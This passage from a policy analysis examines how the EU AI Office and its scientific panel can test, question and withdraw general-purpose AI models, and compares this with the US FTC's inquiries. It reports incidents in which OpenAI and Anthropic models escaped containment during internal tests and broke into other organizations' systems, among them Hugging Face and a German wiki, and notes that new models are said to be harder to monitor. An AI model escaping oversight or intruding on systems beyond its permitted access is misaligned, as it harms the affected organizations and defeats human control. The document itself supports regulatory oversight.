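The AI Office can also test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Panel members can serve as these experts, but they must give up any related panel work if the appointment would affect their impartiality. Such tests could address many weaknesses of black-box evidence, particularly if the experts can examine a version of the model without safeguards.

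*Article 93* gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text does not set that condition for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. A paragraph reproduced by ai-act-law.eu lets the developer avoid some measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue.

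*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have procedural rights, according to a recital of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so a withdrawal would probably take much longer than two weeks.

If the AI Office acts on an alert, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission. An outside scientist has no guaranteed role at that stage, even if the alert depended on their evidence.

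### The panel's first six months

The European Commission invited applications to the expert panel in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, according to the Commission.

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to a lawyer who represents model developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. On September 1, the Commission said it had sent requests to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies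 using new AI powers* (2026).

On October 9, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about recent incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The agenda also covered the difficulty of monitoring new models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen considered the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents. The experts, however, warned that leading companies had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Euronews' reporting.

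Five days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents about their models' break-ins at other organizations, but that the office had found these insufficient.

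After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to these two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, safety and security practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

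The question about every containment breach is especially useful, because OpenAI had declined to count its earlier incidents for Representative Casar.

The panel met in person for the first time on November 23. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. The members also discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Much of that work was therefore still being planned.

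The Commission has not announced any qualified alert. Its account of the November meeting, published two days later, does not mention one. An unannounced alert is still possible, because the Implementing Regulation does not specifically require the Commission to publish alerts. It does require publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests.

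### Models that escape during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act on the incidents it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about. The models broke into other organizations' systems during internal tests, and the European Commission says the rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

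Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the law during testing, but argued that the law becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which has customers there.

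Scannell's reading fits the definition better when a company has never released the model, because the exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, not on where it does damage. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was internal to OpenAI. However, the Commission's reading avoids the strange result of a company having more duties for a model it sells with safeguards than for a stronger one that escapes without them.

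The Commission has a stronger legal basis for requesting information than for issuing an order about the escaped model itself. An order to withdraw a model that nobody can buy would make little sense. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in the EU, and the Commission can ask how they manage the risks of those. If a company uses the same security team and testing methods for released and unreleased models, an escape is evidence about both.

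The same problem affects alerts, because Article 90 also refers to general-purpose models. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, the panel would be safer basing an alert on a released model and using an internal incident as supporting evidence. An outside scientist can help by testing whether the released model shows similar behavior.

### Independence and discretion

The panel's members have considerable independence. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their judgment, and they don't need permission to prepare an alert. The Commission can dismiss a member for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the Implementing Regulation does not list an unwelcome alert as a reason for dismissal. However, the AI Office jointly runs the panel's secretariat, and the Commission decides whose terms to renew.

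Some members know developers' internal practices well. Hjalmar Wijk helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's on-site assessors. They may know better than most academics which records to request. But testing organizations depend on developers for access, which could make their staff reluctant to antagonize a company. The rule on contracts refers to the expert rather than the expert's employer, so the published declarations are worth checking for employers' ties to developers.

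The Implementing Regulation requires a majority vote because an alert could have implications for a developer (recital 10). The vote protects companies from one expert's mistake, and an official would take a warning from 31 experts more seriously than one from a stranger. But a majority is a demanding requirement for a step that may lead only to a request for documents. Even a small chance of a severe danger can justify such a request, yet 31 people with different specialties may hesitate to sign a warning they think is probably false. They could reduce this problem by stating in the alert how likely they think the danger is and asking only for the records that would show whether it is real.

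The two-week deadline that starts once an alert is complete is short compared with the FDA's 180 days for a petition. But the panel's own work has no deadline and could take months. Members would have to agree on an emergency procedure in advance to deal with a jailbreak that criminals might find within days.

The AI Office's discretion is a bigger weakness. Recital 163 of the AI Act describes alerts as a way to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The office must tell the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert, but not when it closes one. The Implementing Regulation also doesn't require the office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, though it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. The office could therefore reject a well-supported alert without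 the public or the member states finding out. Publishing a short notice of each closed alert, with trade secrets removed, would make that harder.

Discretion also leaves room for political pressure. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The AI Office might also fail to act on an alert because it has limited staff. Before the new powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

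The system also relies heavily on how much developers disclose about themselves. Private reporting sometimes works. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. Discussing OpenAI's report on the German wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "Incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

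In November, three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this problem. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. Outside scientists can do some of the checking. Their evidence is most valuable when it gives the panel a specific statement by a developer to compare with the company's records.

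### The US Federal Trade Commission

American officials can begin an inquiry without an expert panel. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On October 14, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarized by Bot Mutiny.

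The FTC's route is simpler because nobody has to collect 31 votes or show that a model poses a risk at Union level. It also depends less on whether a company has released the model, since the FTC can ask whether the company misled customers about its safety practices. But a company can build a dangerous model without deceiving customers or otherwise violating consumer law, and the FTC has no equivalent of the scientific panel to tell it when technical evidence deserves attention.

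The difference has been small in practice so far, because the AI Office also sent its first requests without any announced alert. Break-ins at well-known companies were enough to get officials' attention in both Europe and the United States. An alert would matter more for a danger that had not yet caused a public incident, such as a jailbreak known only to the scientists who found it. In Europe, 31 experts could require the AI Office to make a decision about that evidence, while in the United States the scientists would have to persuade FTC officials.
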